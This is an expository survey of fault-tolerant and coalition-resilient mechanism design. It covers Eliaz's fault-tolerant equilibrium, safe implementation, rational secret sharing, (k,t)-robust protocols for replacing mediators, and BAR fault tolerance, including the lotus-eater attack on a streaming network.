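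Dan and Eva stay honest because objectors must argue against their own apparent interests. If the true list has three supporters and Dan and Eva both object in favour of the kitchen, their objection is invalid because the list shows that they prefer the kitchen. Ben and Cleo could make a valid objection in favour of the kitchen, but neither wants it. So when the majority's list is true, only people who would not gain from overturning the result can do so.

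Suppose all five members name the kitchen and submit a false list on which Cleo prefers the kitchen. If Dan mistakenly submitted the true list and named the roof, Cleo could get the roof by doing the same. Their objection would be valid because both of them prefer the kitchen on the false list. Since one possible mistake would give Cleo a reason to change her report, the false agreement is not a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium.

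In all other cases, the committee gets the option named by whoever submitted the highest number. This prevents a disagreement from settling on a bad outcome, because anyone who dislikes the result can submit a higher number. A disagreement can be stable only if at least four of the five members like the outcome at least as much as any other, and no-veto-power then makes that outcome acceptable.

Four players would not be enough for this mechanism because of its rule about objections. If two players submitted one list and two submitted another, neither pair would be the majority, and the mechanism could not determine which pair was objecting.

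The Byzantine generals problem needs only four participants to tolerate one traitor, but it differs from this one because a traitor can tell each general something different, whereas committee members report once to a designer they trust. If the other members obeyed, three would be enough, since two true reports would outvote a false one. The mechanism needs two more members because those who aren't faulty need a reason to tell the truth.

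Eliaz also suggests that faulty players could be beginners. Suppose a group uses the mechanism repeatedly and each member cares only about the current round. If fewer than n/2 − 1 members are still learning, the outcome is acceptable in every round, so the designer does not have to wait for the beginners to reach equilibrium.

### Which choice rules qualify

For rules that always select a single outcome, k-monotonicity is necessary, and it is sufficient when combined with no-veto-power. For rules that accept several outcomes, the necessary condition is weaker. A fault may move the result from one acceptable outcome to another, so each of the k + 1 players can compare y with a different outcome that the rule used to accept, instead of all using the same x. The three-player example meets this weaker condition because each player's favourite outcome was acceptable. The theorem therefore leaves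 open whether a larger group could implement that kind of rule.

Dictatorship fails even the weaker test for any k above zero. Suppose everybody else ranks the dictator's favourite option last. If she changes her mind, none of them can join her in objecting against their own apparent interests, because any change would suit them.

Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe implementation*, cite a 1977 result by Muller and Satterthwaite that when players may have any strict preferences, a monotonic rule that selects one outcome at a time, and can select any of three or more, must be a dictatorship. Since k-monotonicity implies monotonicity, no such rule can tolerate even one fault. The designer must therefore use a rule that can select several outcomes at once, choose between only two outcomes, or know something about the players' preferences.

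In an exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own, the designer knows that each trader cares only about her own bundle. Eliaz aims for a competitive outcome, in which one set of prices applies to everyone and each trader gets the bundle she likes best among those she can afford by selling what she brought. (His version considers only bundles no larger than the total supply.)

With five traders and one possible fault, each trader announces prices and a division of all the goods. If four agree, and everybody can afford her bundle, the mechanism carries out that division. If exactly three agree, the other two can overturn it by jointly proposing a different division at the same prices. Everyone must be able to afford her new bundle, and both objectors' bundles must change. If the majority has announced the true competitive outcome, each trader already has her best affordable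 bundle and does not want to object. Otherwise, at least one trader would gain by joining an objection. The mechanism can therefore check an objection by arithmetic, without information about preferences.

It also avoids the contest over numbers. When agreement breaks down further, players trade only within groups of at least two who agree on how to divide their own goods, and everyone else keeps what she brought.

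Eliaz gives a similar mechanism for awarding a prize to the person who values it most, which Cleo's false bid prevented in the auction. Each of five people names a winner, and a name with four votes wins. A name with exactly three votes also wins, unless the other two voters agree on someone other than themselves. This restriction prevents two people from awarding the prize to one of themselves. The mechanism uses no payments, but it requires everybody to know who values the prize most and to have unusual preferences. A person who does not get the prize must want it to go to whoever values it most, and must prefer that nobody gets it rather than anyone else.

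### False agreements survive

When all five committee members submit the false list, they are not in a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium, but they are in an ordinary Nash equilibrium because none of them can change the result alone. They are also in a Nash equilibrium when they all submit *any* other list with an option the choice rule accepts for it. If the members are competent and trust one another to be competent, the protection against mistakes prevents Cleo from exposing a lie by herself, just as the seller could not report high quality alone.

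Eliaz replies that players are unlikely to settle on such an equilibrium, because each would need to know exactly what the others predict about the faulty players, which is very hard to predict. A fault-tolerant equilibrium requires no such predictions, so players may coordinate on one instead. This argument is plausible for strangers who use the mechanism once, but it seems much less convincing for a committee that has submitted the same false list every year, since its members can expect the pattern to continue without predicting one another's mistakes.

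Gavan and Penta show that, for a rule selecting a single outcome, a mechanism can make every Nash equilibrium outcome acceptable and still keep faults harmless only if the rule selects the same outcome whatever the players want. If no single player can change the result, the players' reports are a Nash equilibrium under *any* preferences, so the result would have to be acceptable under any preferences too. A cleverer mechanism therefore could not remove the surviving false agreements, because they follow from outcome robustness itself. This argument does not apply to some rules that accept several outcomes.

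Gavan and Penta respond by distinguishing the designer's target outcomes from a wider set that she could tolerate. In their "safe implementation", every Nash equilibrium must produce a target outcome, and the outcome must stay within the wider set if up to k players deviate. In some economies with two divisible goods, the designer can keep the outcome after such deviations as close to the target as she likes, provided that k is less than half of n. But this approach gives up Eliaz's incentive robustness, because it only requires that players have a reason to follow the rules when everyone else does.

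Even a weak safety requirement can be impossible to meet. Suppose the designer wants only to ensure that departures never leave any player with her least favourite outcome. If players may have any preferences and there are at least as many players as outcomes, every outcome might be some player's least favourite, so no outcome would meet the requirement.

*Outcome-robust mechanisms for Nash implementation* (Shoukry, 2019) uses the stricter requirement that the outcome still satisfy the choice rule after players deviate. According to Gavan and Penta, Shoukry obtained positive results by allowing payments and assuming that players prefer telling the truth. *Safe implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025) extends safe implementation to equilibria in which players may randomise.

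### Getting the number of faults wrong

A mechanism that tolerates k faulty players may fail when everybody knows that there are fewer, so choosing a k higher than the likely number of faults is not always safer. With fewer faults, the players have fewer possible mistakes to worry about, so more profiles count as equilibria, and some of the additional ones may be bad. The committee's false agreement, for example, is an equilibrium when k = 0 but not when k = 1.

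Eliaz acknowledges this sensitivity. He compares the designer to a computer engineer who builds a network for clients and tells them how many faults it can tolerate. He leaves it to future research to find a mechanism that also works for every smaller number.

He also wrote that if a designer can implement a rule with fault tolerance, she can also implement it in ordinary Nash equilibrium. Gavan and Penta found a counterexample among rules that accept several outcomes. It has only three players, so it also shows that some rules can tolerate one fault with fewer than the five players the general theorem requires. In one state, all three players share a favourite outcome that the rule does not accept, and no mechanism can exclude it under Nash equilibrium without violating the rule elsewhere. Gavan and Penta's mechanism has a Nash equilibrium that produces this outcome, but if one player made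 a mistake, another would have a reason to deviate, so the equilibrium is not 1-fault-tolerant.

### Numbers, honesty and private information

Implementation theory often uses integer games, in which players compete to name the highest number. These games remove bad equilibria because no move is sure to win when somebody can always name a higher number. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux call such mechanisms "unappealing for well-known reasons". Eliaz used an integer game to prove a theorem about all suitable rules, and he answers the complaint by arguing that particular settings allow more natural mechanisms, such as the ones for trading goods and awarding a prize.

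A slight preference for honesty makes a much simpler mechanism possible in general. Ortner (2015), in *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, assumes that players prefer to tell the truth whenever a lie would gain them nothing. Each player reports the state, meaning the facts that determine the players' preferences. If more than half report the same state, the designer carries out the outcome the choice rule selects for that state. Otherwise, she carries out a fixed outcome, which need not be a punishment.

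Ortner proves that with at least five players, this mechanism implements any single-valued choice rule in 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium, including those that are not 1-monotonic. Suppose there are five players and all but one tell the truth. Each truthful player faces three other true reports, which are already a majority, so she has nothing to gain by lying. With four players, she would face only two other true reports, and her own report could decide the result.

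Suppose instead that all five players report the same false state. Each would rather be honest, because her lie doesn't change the result. If only three report it, each may have a reason to keep lying, since her report may affect the result. But if one of the other two mistakenly reported the same false state, none of the three could change the result alone, and each would prefer to tell the truth. Lying by three players is therefore not a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium, though it may be an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

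These mechanisms all assume that players know one another's preferences, which is reasonable for a small committee but much less so for an auction among strangers. Doghmi and Ziad (2007), in *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies*, extend Eliaz's theorem to traders with private information, with the same limit on k. They assume that any k traders could work out the full state by pooling what they know. When k = 1, this means each trader knows the state, as in the original theorem. Their extension therefore allows private information only when k is at least 2, which requires at least seven traders.

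The players must also know the preferences of those who turn out to be faulty. This assumption is more plausible for Cleo, who wanted the roof and ticked the wrong box, than for a saboteur whose aims are hidden. Eliaz shows that his results still hold when the faulty players' preferences are unknown, provided all the non-faulty players have the *same* preferences and the choice rule considers only those. Each player then reports one set of preferences instead of a list. These conditions could describe a community that wants to protect a shared goal from a few outsiders it cannot identify, but they rule out disagreements like the committee's over the roof and the kitchen.

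### When mistakes improve the outcome

While Eliaz tries to make mistakes harmless, Othman and Sandholm ask in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* whether a designer could benefit from them. They start from the revelation principle, which holds that if a mechanism achieves some result in equilibrium, another mechanism can achieve the same result with truthful reporting. The designer builds each player's best lie into the rules, so the player no longer has to tell it. This has led designers to concentrate on truthful mechanisms, but the two mechanisms are equivalent only if the players would have found their best lies in the original one.

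Othman and Sandholm call a mechanism manipulation-optimal if it does as well as the best truthful mechanism when everyone plays optimally, and strictly better whenever anyone who should lie fails to find her best lie. In their example, adapted from earlier work by Conitzer and Sandholm, a manager needs a team with or without friends. She gets 1 from a team without friends and 0 from a team with them. If she has a preference about friendships, she gets 3 more when the team matches it. The director of human resources gets 2 from a team with friends and 0 from a team without them.

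If the manager has no such preference, the total is 2 with friends and 1 without. A truthful mechanism has to give her a team without friends, for a total of 1, because otherwise she would gain 1 by pretending to want such a team. A manipulable mechanism can assign friends to any manager who reports no preference. The total is then 2 unless she finds the profitable lie, in which case it is 1, the same as under the truthful mechanism. In Conitzer and Sandholm's version, she can tell the lie only by naming a team in which nobody is friends with anybody else. Finding such a team is NP-hard, so no known method works quickly in every large case.

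Such mechanisms are rare, because a player can have more than one type that benefits from lying only if those types' best lies lead to the same outcomes. Suppose a player has two types with different best lies. If the first type mistakenly tells the second type's lie, she cannot gain, so the designer's objective can improve only if the part that excludes her payoff improves. That part depends on which lie she tells and not on her type, so the second type's lie must be better for it than the first type's. But if the second type mistakenly tells the first type's lie, the same reasoning implies the reverse, which is a contradiction.

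Othman and Sandholm also rule out manipulation-optimal mechanisms with dominant strategies when the players are alike, the mechanism treats them alike and the designer cares only about their total welfare. Such mechanisms can exist if the designer also has interests of her own. Othman and Sandholm assume throughout that players who do best by telling the truth will tell it, so the designer gains from players who lie badly but has no protection against a saboteur or an honest type who makes a mistake. They are less discouraged about voting, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible outcomes is open to manipulation, so a designer who uses such a rule is not passing up a better truthful one.

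## Equilibria that withstand coalitions and malicious players

Eliaz's equilibrium condition allows up to k players to do anything, but it rules out profitable deviations only by one remaining player at a time. Players who can communicate may also deviate together. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues defined an equilibrium that withstands both players who collude for gain and players who may do anything, with a separate limit on the number of each.

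### Deviating together

In their 2011 survey, Abraham and colleagues use a game to show what Nash equilibrium misses. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each player gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0.

Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to 1 alone gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. But two players who switch together get 2 each. The Nash inequality doesn't rule this out because it covers only deviations by a single player.

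Write K for a group that deviates together and bₖ for its members' actions. The recommended strategies s are k-resilient if, for every group K of at most k players and every bₖ, at least one member i of K has

uᵢ(bₖ, s₋ₖ) ≤ uᵢ(s)

In other words, no group of k or fewer players can make all its members better off. When k = 1, this is Nash equilibrium. (Eliaz wrote k for the number of faulty players. From here on, k is the size of a coalition and t is the number of faulty players.)

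The 2006 paper used a stronger version, in which the inequality must hold for *every* member of K. This covers coalitions that benefit only one member, who may have hacked the others' computers, threatened them or paid them. Suppose exactly two players choose 1. They already have the highest payoff, and nobody else can gain while they both keep choosing 1, so the arrangement is k-resilient for every k. But it is not strongly 2-resilient, because a third player who takes control of one of their computers can switch that player's choice to 0, choose 1 herself and raise her own payoff from 0 to 2.

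Robert Aumann introduced resilience to coalitions in 1959, but game theorists have studied it little. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that resilient equilibria often don't exist, whereas Nash proved that Nash equilibria always do. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two suspects does best by confessing whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess. That equilibrium is not 2-resilient, because both suspects would be better off if they both stayed silent.

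It also matters whether colluders can talk once the game has begun. Suppose one player knows the result of a coin toss. Another wins 5 for guessing it, loses 5 for guessing wrong and gets 1 for passing. Passing is best for a player who must guess blindly, but if the two share the winnings, the first can tell the second the result and they win 5. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, use a more elaborate game of this kind to argue that a definition of resilience should let colluders communicate freely, as theirs does.

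### Adding players who may do anything

Resilience assumes that colluders deviate only for gain. To deal with the rest, Abraham and colleagues define a property called immunity. The strategies s are t-immune if, for every group M of at most t players, every aₘ and every player i outside M,

uᵢ(aₘ, s₋ₘ) ≥ uᵢ(s)

An equilibrium is t-immune if no group of up to t faulty players can make anyone else worse off. In the bargaining game, the equilibrium in which everyone stays is k-resilient for every k, but it is not even 1-immune, because one player's departure lowers each other player's payoff by 2.

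Abraham and colleagues point out that immunity is equivalent to letting nature pick up to t players before play starts and give them any preferences. An attacker can therefore be modeled as a player with unusual preferences, as long as the proof covers every preference she might have and the number of such players is limited.

A system can be both resilient and immune and still fail when the two kinds of deviation occur together. Suppose a club has five officers, and any two of them can withdraw money by signing a cheque together. No officer can steal alone, so honesty is 1-resilient. If one officer carelessly signs blank cheques, nobody loses anything as long as the others are honest, so honesty is also 1-immune. But a dishonest officer who finds one of the blank cheques can add her own signature and take the money.

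(k,t)-robustness rules this out. It requires t-immunity and also that, for every coalition K of at most k players, every separate group M of at most t players, and all actions bₖ and aₘ, at least one member i of K has

uᵢ(bₖ; aₘ) ≤ uᵢ(sₖ; aₘ)

On both sides of the inequality, the faulty group plays aₘ and everyone outside the two groups follows s. The coalition must therefore have no profitable deviation even with the faulty players' help, and even if it knows who they are and what they are doing. The 2006 definition omitted the separate immunity requirement, which the later papers add. Without that requirement, any strategies satisfy the definition when k = 0, because there is no coalition for the inequality to apply to.

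Abraham and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee of "no regrets" because colluders who later learned which players were faulty would still not wish they had acted differently. *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* (Wong, Clement and colleagues, 2011) examines such regret-free conditions for peer-to-peer services.

When k = 1, the inequality is Eliaz's condition for an equilibrium that tolerates t faults. A (1,t)-robust equilibrium is therefore a t-fault-tolerant equilibrium that is also t-immune. Honest bidding in the second-price auction satisfies Eliaz's condition for any number of faults, but it is not 1-immune because Cleo's bid of 100 cost Ana her gain of 2.

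Eliaz's outcome robustness can allow losses that immunity forbids. When one flatmate's false report raised the median payment from 30 to 40, the outcome was still acceptable, but the flatmate whose ideal was 20 was worse off. Conversely, immunity allows a mistake that makes everyone else better off, even if the choice rule excludes the resulting outcome.

### Sharing a secret among selfish people

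Secret sharing is a method of dividing a secret among n people so that any m of them can recover it together, while fewer than m learn nothing. In Adi Shamir's scheme from 1979, the secret is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the curve. If m = 2, the curve is a straight line. For a secret of 7, the line might be 7 + 2x, and three people might receive the heights 9, 11 and 13 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two points determine the line, but one point is consistent with every possible secret. If m = 3, the curve is a parabola. (Real schemes use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers.)

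Shamir's scheme assumes that enough people will hand over their shares to reconstruct the secret. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) ask what happens if each person mainly wants to learn the secret but also prefers that as few others as possible learn it.

If everyone broadcasts at the same moment, a player's share cannot influence whether the others send theirs, so sending it can only help the others learn the secret. When all n shares are necessary, a player who withholds hers while the others send theirs becomes the only one to know the secret, so everyone sending is not a Nash equilibrium. When fewer are necessary, everyone sending is a Nash equilibrium, because a single missing share makes no difference. But sending is still weakly dominated, meaning that withholding is never worse and sometimes better.

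More rounds of communication don't help if everybody knows when the last one will be. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The same reasoning leads rational players to defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Halpern and Teague prove that if players keep discarding weakly dominated strategies, no strategy that reveals a share survives in any protocol with a known time limit.

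Their solution is to make the players uncertain about which round will be the last. Suppose three people hold shares of a secret, and all three are needed to recover it. Each person gets 0 if nobody learns the secret, 1 if everyone does, and 3 if she alone does. In each round, everyone privately tosses a fair coin, sends her share to the others if it lands heads, and then reveals the coin. If someone has cheated, the others stop for good. If the round was honest but not everyone learned the secret, the issuer distributes fresh shares and the players try again.

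A player who tosses heads and withholds her share has a 1/4 chance that both other players also tossed heads, in which case she alone learns the secret. Otherwise, they catch her and nobody learns it. Cheating is worth 3/4 to her on average, compared with 1 for honesty.

This version fails if exactly two coins land heads, because the player who tossed tails can combine the two shares she receives with her own to learn the secret, and then has no reason to continue. Halpern and Teague therefore have the players exchange scrambled messages that reveal whether the number of heads is odd, but not who tossed what. Players who tossed heads send their shares only if the number is odd. When it is odd, either all three send and everyone learns the secret, or only one sends and nobody learns it.

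If each coin lands heads with probability α, a player who is supposed to send her share knows that the other two coins are either both heads or both tails. The chance that both are heads is

q = α² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

Player i does worse by cheating if q·uᵢ(only i learns) + (1 − q)·uᵢ(nobody learns) is less than uᵢ(everyone learns). With the payoffs above, q must be less than 1/3. A fair coin no longer works, because it makes q 1/2. Lowering the probability of heads, α, to 1/3 lowers q to 1/5, but the protocol then takes an average of 5/α³ = 135 rounds of messages. The more a player gains from being the only one to learn, the smaller α must be and the more rounds the protocol takes.

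This protocol requires at least three people, an issuer who remains available, and a designer who knows enough about the payoffs to choose α. Abraham and colleagues removed the first two requirements. They first imagine a trusted helper who knows the curve. In each round, the helper distributes fresh shares of the real secret with probability α and shares of zero otherwise, without revealing which. Everybody knows that zero is not the secret. The players then send one another their shares. They continue as long as the reconstructed value is zero, and stop permanently if anyone fails to send or if the shares are inconsistent.

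A player cannot tell whether a round is real until she has sent her share. If she withholds or falsifies it, she can gain only in a real round, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

α ≤ (uᵢ(everyone learns) − uᵢ(nobody learns)) / (uᵢ(best case) − uᵢ(nobody learns))

With the same payoffs, α can be as high as 1/3, and the players recover the secret after three rounds on average. A coalition with fewer than m members gains nothing by pooling its shares, so if all n shares are needed, the protocol resists every coalition that leaves out at least one player.

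The method also works for two people. Halpern and Teague had concluded that two people could never share a secret this way, but Abraham and colleagues found that the earlier argument assumed a player must know when she is sending a useful share.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

The helper is a mediator, a trusted party who collects private messages from the players and sends each of them a private reply. Many problems are easy with a mediator. The Byzantine generals, for instance, could each send her a vote and then follow the majority she reports. But the players may not have anyone they all trust, so game theorists and cryptographers have asked when they can achieve the same result through cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind anyone or directly affect payoffs.

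Suppose three colleagues want to know their total salary without revealing their individual salaries. Each splits her salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each colleague. She adds up the three numbers she now holds and announces the sum. The three announcements add up to the total, but nobody can work out another person's salary. Cryptographers have extended this idea to any calculation by having the players hold shares of every intermediate result.

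A player who stays silent in the last step would learn the total while the others would not. That step is therefore a secret-sharing problem, which the randomised protocol solves. The players can also replace the helper with a shared calculation, since none of them then knows which rounds are real.

Some calculations fail even with a mediator. Suppose each player has a private 0 or 1, and they all want to know whether the number of ones is odd. A player who lies about her digit reverses the answer for everybody, but she can correct it for herself. Faulty players may also supply false inputs, which no protocol can prevent. Abraham and colleagues therefore accept an answer if it is correct for some set of inputs that differs from the true one in at most t places. This standard is reasonable for the median of a large data set but poor for an election that a single vote could decide.

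The number of players required depends on what else they can rely on. Two of the thresholds follow from counting shares. If k colluders and t faulty players might pool their shares, recovering the secret must take at least k + t + 1 shares. The other players must also be able to recover it when all k + t send false shares. An error-correcting code allows this, but it needs two additional shares for each false one, so the number of players n must be at least (k + t + 1) + 2(k + t), or n > 3(k + t). Nobody has to know anyone's payoffs, because cheating cannot change the result.

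Fewer players are enough if they know the payoffs and have a punishment strategy. If all but k + t players adopt this strategy, those k + t end up worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever they do. In secret sharing, the punishment is to stop talking. The players then only need to *detect* a colluder's lie, because the threat of punishment deters her from lying. A share known to be false is no worse than a missing one, which takes only one additional share to replace. Faulty players don't respond to threats, so each of them still requires two additional shares. The total needed is (k + t + 1) + k + 2t players, or n > 2k + 3t.

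The table gives the thresholds from Abraham and colleagues for players who communicate over private channels, with messages that arrive on time. "Within ε" means that a coalition may gain by deviating, but at least one of its members can gain no more than ε, which the designer can make as small as she likes. The last column gives the smallest number of players needed to tolerate one selfish player and one faulty one.

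| What the players can rely on | Result | Players needed | k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | Exact, with a fixed time limit | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Punishment strategy | Exact, with no fixed time limit | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Broadcasts that reach everyone identically | Within ε | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography | Within ε | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Within ε | n > k + t | 3 |

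Every row except the first depends on knowing the players' payoffs. In the two rows with cryptography, the protocol takes longer as ε gets smaller, unless the players also have a punishment strategy. The 2006 paper had required both cryptography and a punishment strategy for its lowest threshold, n > k + 2t.

With k = 0, the first row gives the threshold for the Byzantine generals' problem, which is also used to prove that fewer players are not enough. Abraham and colleagues construct games in which players who could replace the mediator could also solve a version of the generals' problem that is known to be impossible. These proofs show that *some* equilibria cannot be achieved below each threshold, though others may still be achievable with fewer players.

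They also prove that protocols in the second row cannot have a fixed time limit when n is 3k + 3t or less. With a fixed limit, there would be a last moment at which some player still didn't know the answer. Nothing could deter another player from sending her a misleading message at that moment, because the others would have nothing left to withhold. Deadlines cause a similar problem in secret sharing, but here the protocol fails even as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A three-player protocol that Elchanan Ben-Porath published in 2003 always ended within a fixed number of rounds, so it could not work in general.

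These protocols let players reproduce an equilibrium without the mediator, but only if the equilibrium with the mediator is already (k,t)-robust. Instead of the mediator, they must trust something else, such as the privacy of their channels or the directory of keys. Abraham and colleagues argue that this may be easier on the internet, where alliances change too quickly for each new group to find a mediator.

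### When messages can be late

If every message arrives by a known time, a missing message proves that somebody has misbehaved. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) assume only that every message arrives eventually. Nobody knows how long a message will take or can assign probabilities to the delay, so they require the strategies to be an equilibrium whatever the delays are, as in an ex post equilibrium.

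A player waiting for a message cannot tell whether the sender is faulty or the network is slow, so she must be ready to continue without hearing from k + t of the others. But the missing messages may all be from honest players, while the messages from all k + t dishonest players have arrived. The threshold for an exact result without a punishment strategy therefore rises by k + t, to n > 4(k + t), which requires at least nine players when k = t = 1. Geffner and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems with Rational and Malicious Agents*, prove that no lower threshold works for every equilibrium.

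If the designer accepts a small error, n > 3(k + t) is enough, which is seven players in the same case.

Punishment is harder to arrange, because a player who waits forever for a message never gets a chance to punish anyone. One solution is for each player to leave a "will" that specifies her move if the conversation never ends. With wills, known payoffs and a punishment strategy, the exact threshold is n > 3k + 4t, or eight players when k = t = 1. It falls to n > 2k + 3t, or six players, if the designer also accepts a small error and the punishment works against as many as 2k + 2t players. Wills make sense if someone can carry them out. In other settings, a player who never moves is assigned a default move she didn't choose, and the threat works only if that default is a punishment.

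### When messages cost anything at all

Messages in cheap talk are free by definition, but real messages use bandwidth and electricity. Abraham and colleagues show that if sending a message reduces the sender's payoff even slightly, no useful protocol that requires some player to send a message to another can be (1,1)-robust, however many players there are. Suppose each player benefits if the protocol succeeds, and loses a small amount c for every message she sends. Sending nothing is then an equilibrium, but a useless one. The proof that no useful protocol is (1,1)-robust starts by assuming that one is.

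1. Suppose that s is (1,1)-robust and that the protocol sometimes succeeds. Success requires communication, so with some positive probability somebody sends a message. Choose a possible first message, and call its sender i and its recipient j.
2. Now suppose that j is faulty and never sends anything to anyone. One faulty player is allowed, so following s must still be best for i.
3. Nobody sends anything before i's message, so j's silence cannot have affected anyone yet. Player i therefore still sends the message with positive probability.
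4. Suppose that i instead follows s in every other respect but sends nothing to j. Since j never reacts to messages or passes them on, nobody else behaves any differently. The outcome is the same, and i saves at least c whenever she would have sent the message.
5. Player i is therefore better off deviating from s, which contradicts the assumption that s is (1,1)-robust.

The argument does not depend on the number of players, so adding more cannot help. It does not use immunity either, so it also rules out a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium in Eliaz's sense. Eliaz's own mechanisms avoid the problem because participants report to a designer who is never faulty, and reporting itself does not lower their utility.

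The cost of the message only breaks a tie, since writing to a silent player would be pointless but harmless if messages were free. The argument depends on the premise that following the rules must be best against *each* possible behaviour of the faulty player, as if i knew what j was going to do. In practice, i doesn't know that j will stay silent. If one colleague in a hundred is silent, and messages to the others are worth far more to i than they cost, i has good reason to write to all of them. Player i would regret one of those messages after learning who had been silent, and (1,1)-robustness does not allow even that much regret.

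The proof also depends on messages going to one recipient at a time. If player i broadcast one message to everybody, it would not be wasted just because one listener stayed silent. A third party who refunded the cost of every message would also remove the problem, but would have to be reliable, like the mediator the players were trying to do without. Designers who can arrange neither can still weaken the equilibrium condition by assuming that players are cautious about what they don't know or that they ignore very small gains.

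## Weaker guarantees when full robustness is impossible

### Players who assume the worst

A cautious player judges each strategy by the lowest payoff it could bring her. Clement, Napper and colleagues, in *A Theory of BAR Games*, define an equilibrium for players of this kind. For every player i and every alternative bᵢ,

min uᵢ(sᵢ; aₘ) ≥ min uᵢ(bᵢ; aₘ)

Each minimum is taken over every group M of at most t faulty players and everything they might do. Eliaz's condition compares the two strategies against the same faulty behaviour and requires sᵢ to do at least as well in every case. The condition here compares only their worst-case payoffs, which may arise from different faulty behaviour. Any profile that meets Eliaz's condition also meets this one, but the reverse is not true.

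Suppose a warning is worth 10 to Ana if it reaches a reliable colleague, each message she sends reduces her payoff by 1, and either Ben or Cleo may be faulty. Writing to both gives her 8 whatever happens. Writing only to Ben gives her −1 if he is faulty, and writing to nobody gives her 0. If Ana is cautious, she therefore writes to both. She may later regret one of the messages, so her strategy would fail (1,1)-robustness.

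Caution can also prevent cooperation. In the bargaining game, staying risks a payoff of 0 and going home guarantees 1, so if one player might be faulty, every cautious player goes home. Clement and colleagues' framework also lets players weigh faults by their probability, but then the designer has to know the probabilities the players assign.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into Byzantine (faulty), altruistic and rational (BAR). Altruistic participants run the recommended program even when another would suit them better. Rational participants depart from it only for a net gain, and they assume that the Byzantine ones will act in whatever way harms them most. Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a backup service whose members store copies of one another's files. With n members, the service tolerates up to (n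 − 2)/3 Byzantine ones, even if all the others are rational.

A member of the service signs a promise to store a particular file, and if she later returns different data, her two signed messages prove that she broke the promise. Failing to send a message is harder to punish, because an outsider cannot tell whether the sender never sent it or the recipient is lying. Members therefore refuse to serve anyone who owes them a message, and they can impose extra work on anyone who answers late. Where a member could choose between a helpful message and an evasive one, the protocol makes both use the same amount of resources. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data after three of them failed.

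Aiyer and colleagues justify the worst-case attitude by assuming that members value the backup far more than the resources it uses, so they would not accept any extra risk of losing it to save resources. This is plausible for the only copy of a thesis, but less so for a film that can be downloaded again. They also treat colluders as faulty, so friends who cheat together for profit count toward the number of faults the system can tolerate. A trusted authority must also control who joins, because otherwise one person could enrol under hundreds of names. A university could do this for the 500 dormitory residents they had in mind.

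Abraham and colleagues also point out that if the faulty players behave in a way the rational players did not plan for, the rational players' strategy may be "painfully far from a best response".

### A classic protocol that cautious players abandon

Clement and colleagues tested a standard solution to the broadcast problem, in which a leader announces a value and all non-faulty players must end up with the same value. In Dolev and Strong's protocol, the leader signs a value and sends it to everyone. Anyone who receives a value she has not seen before adds her signature and forwards it to everyone who has not signed it. She forwards at most two values, since two are enough to expose the leader. After t + 1 rounds, each player accepts the value if she has seen only one, and otherwise concludes that the leader was faulty.

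With ten players and up to two faulty ones, the protocol requires a player who receives the value directly from the leader to forward it to the other eight. Forwarding it to two is enough, because those two and the leader make three players who have the value, and at least one of them is not faulty and will send it to everybody. In general, before the last round, she needs to forward a value to only enough players to bring the total, including those who have already signed, to t + 1. She gets the same result with fewer messages, even in the worst case, so the protocol is not an equilibrium when sending messages lowers a player's utility at all and n is greater than t + 2.

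If every rational player economises in this way, nobody may be left to send the value to everybody. Clement and colleagues prove that when t is at least 2, the faulty players can then make the others disagree in every broadcast. The original protocol is (k,t)-robust if sending messages doesn't reduce a player's payoff, but even a tiny reduction is enough for selfish players to break it. They also designed a replacement that is an equilibrium for cautious players however many of the others are faulty, and the communication it requires grows at the same rate as in the original.

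### The lotus-eater attack

*The Lotus-Eater Attack* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2008) describes an attacker who disables a network by being generous to some of its members. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which the lotus-eaters do Odysseus's men no harm but give them a fruit that makes them stop caring about going home.

The attack's main target is BAR Gossip, a video-streaming system based on the BAR model. The broadcaster sends each piece of the video to a few random viewers, who then trade pieces one for one with random partners. Trading prevents free riding because a viewer has to give to receive. But a viewer who already has every piece gains nothing from a trade, so she stops. The attacker gives free pieces to about 70% of the viewers, and the remaining 30% can hardly find anyone to trade with.

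In simulations with 250 viewers, the video was usable for those who received more than 93% of the pieces. An attacker who refused to share needed to control 42% of the network to push the worst-served viewers below that level. An attacker who gave pieces away during ordinary trading turns needed 22%, and one who could send them immediately to a favoured group of viewers needed 4%. By changing the favoured group over time, the attacker could make the service unreliable for everyone.

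The favoured viewers follow the rules and still have every incentive to do so, even though the outcome fails for the others. Aiyer and colleagues had warned that it is not enough to test a protocol against the attacks its designers think of. In BAR Gossip's own tests, the faulty viewers wasted others' bandwidth by starting trades and never completing them, which turned out to be a much weaker attack than this one.

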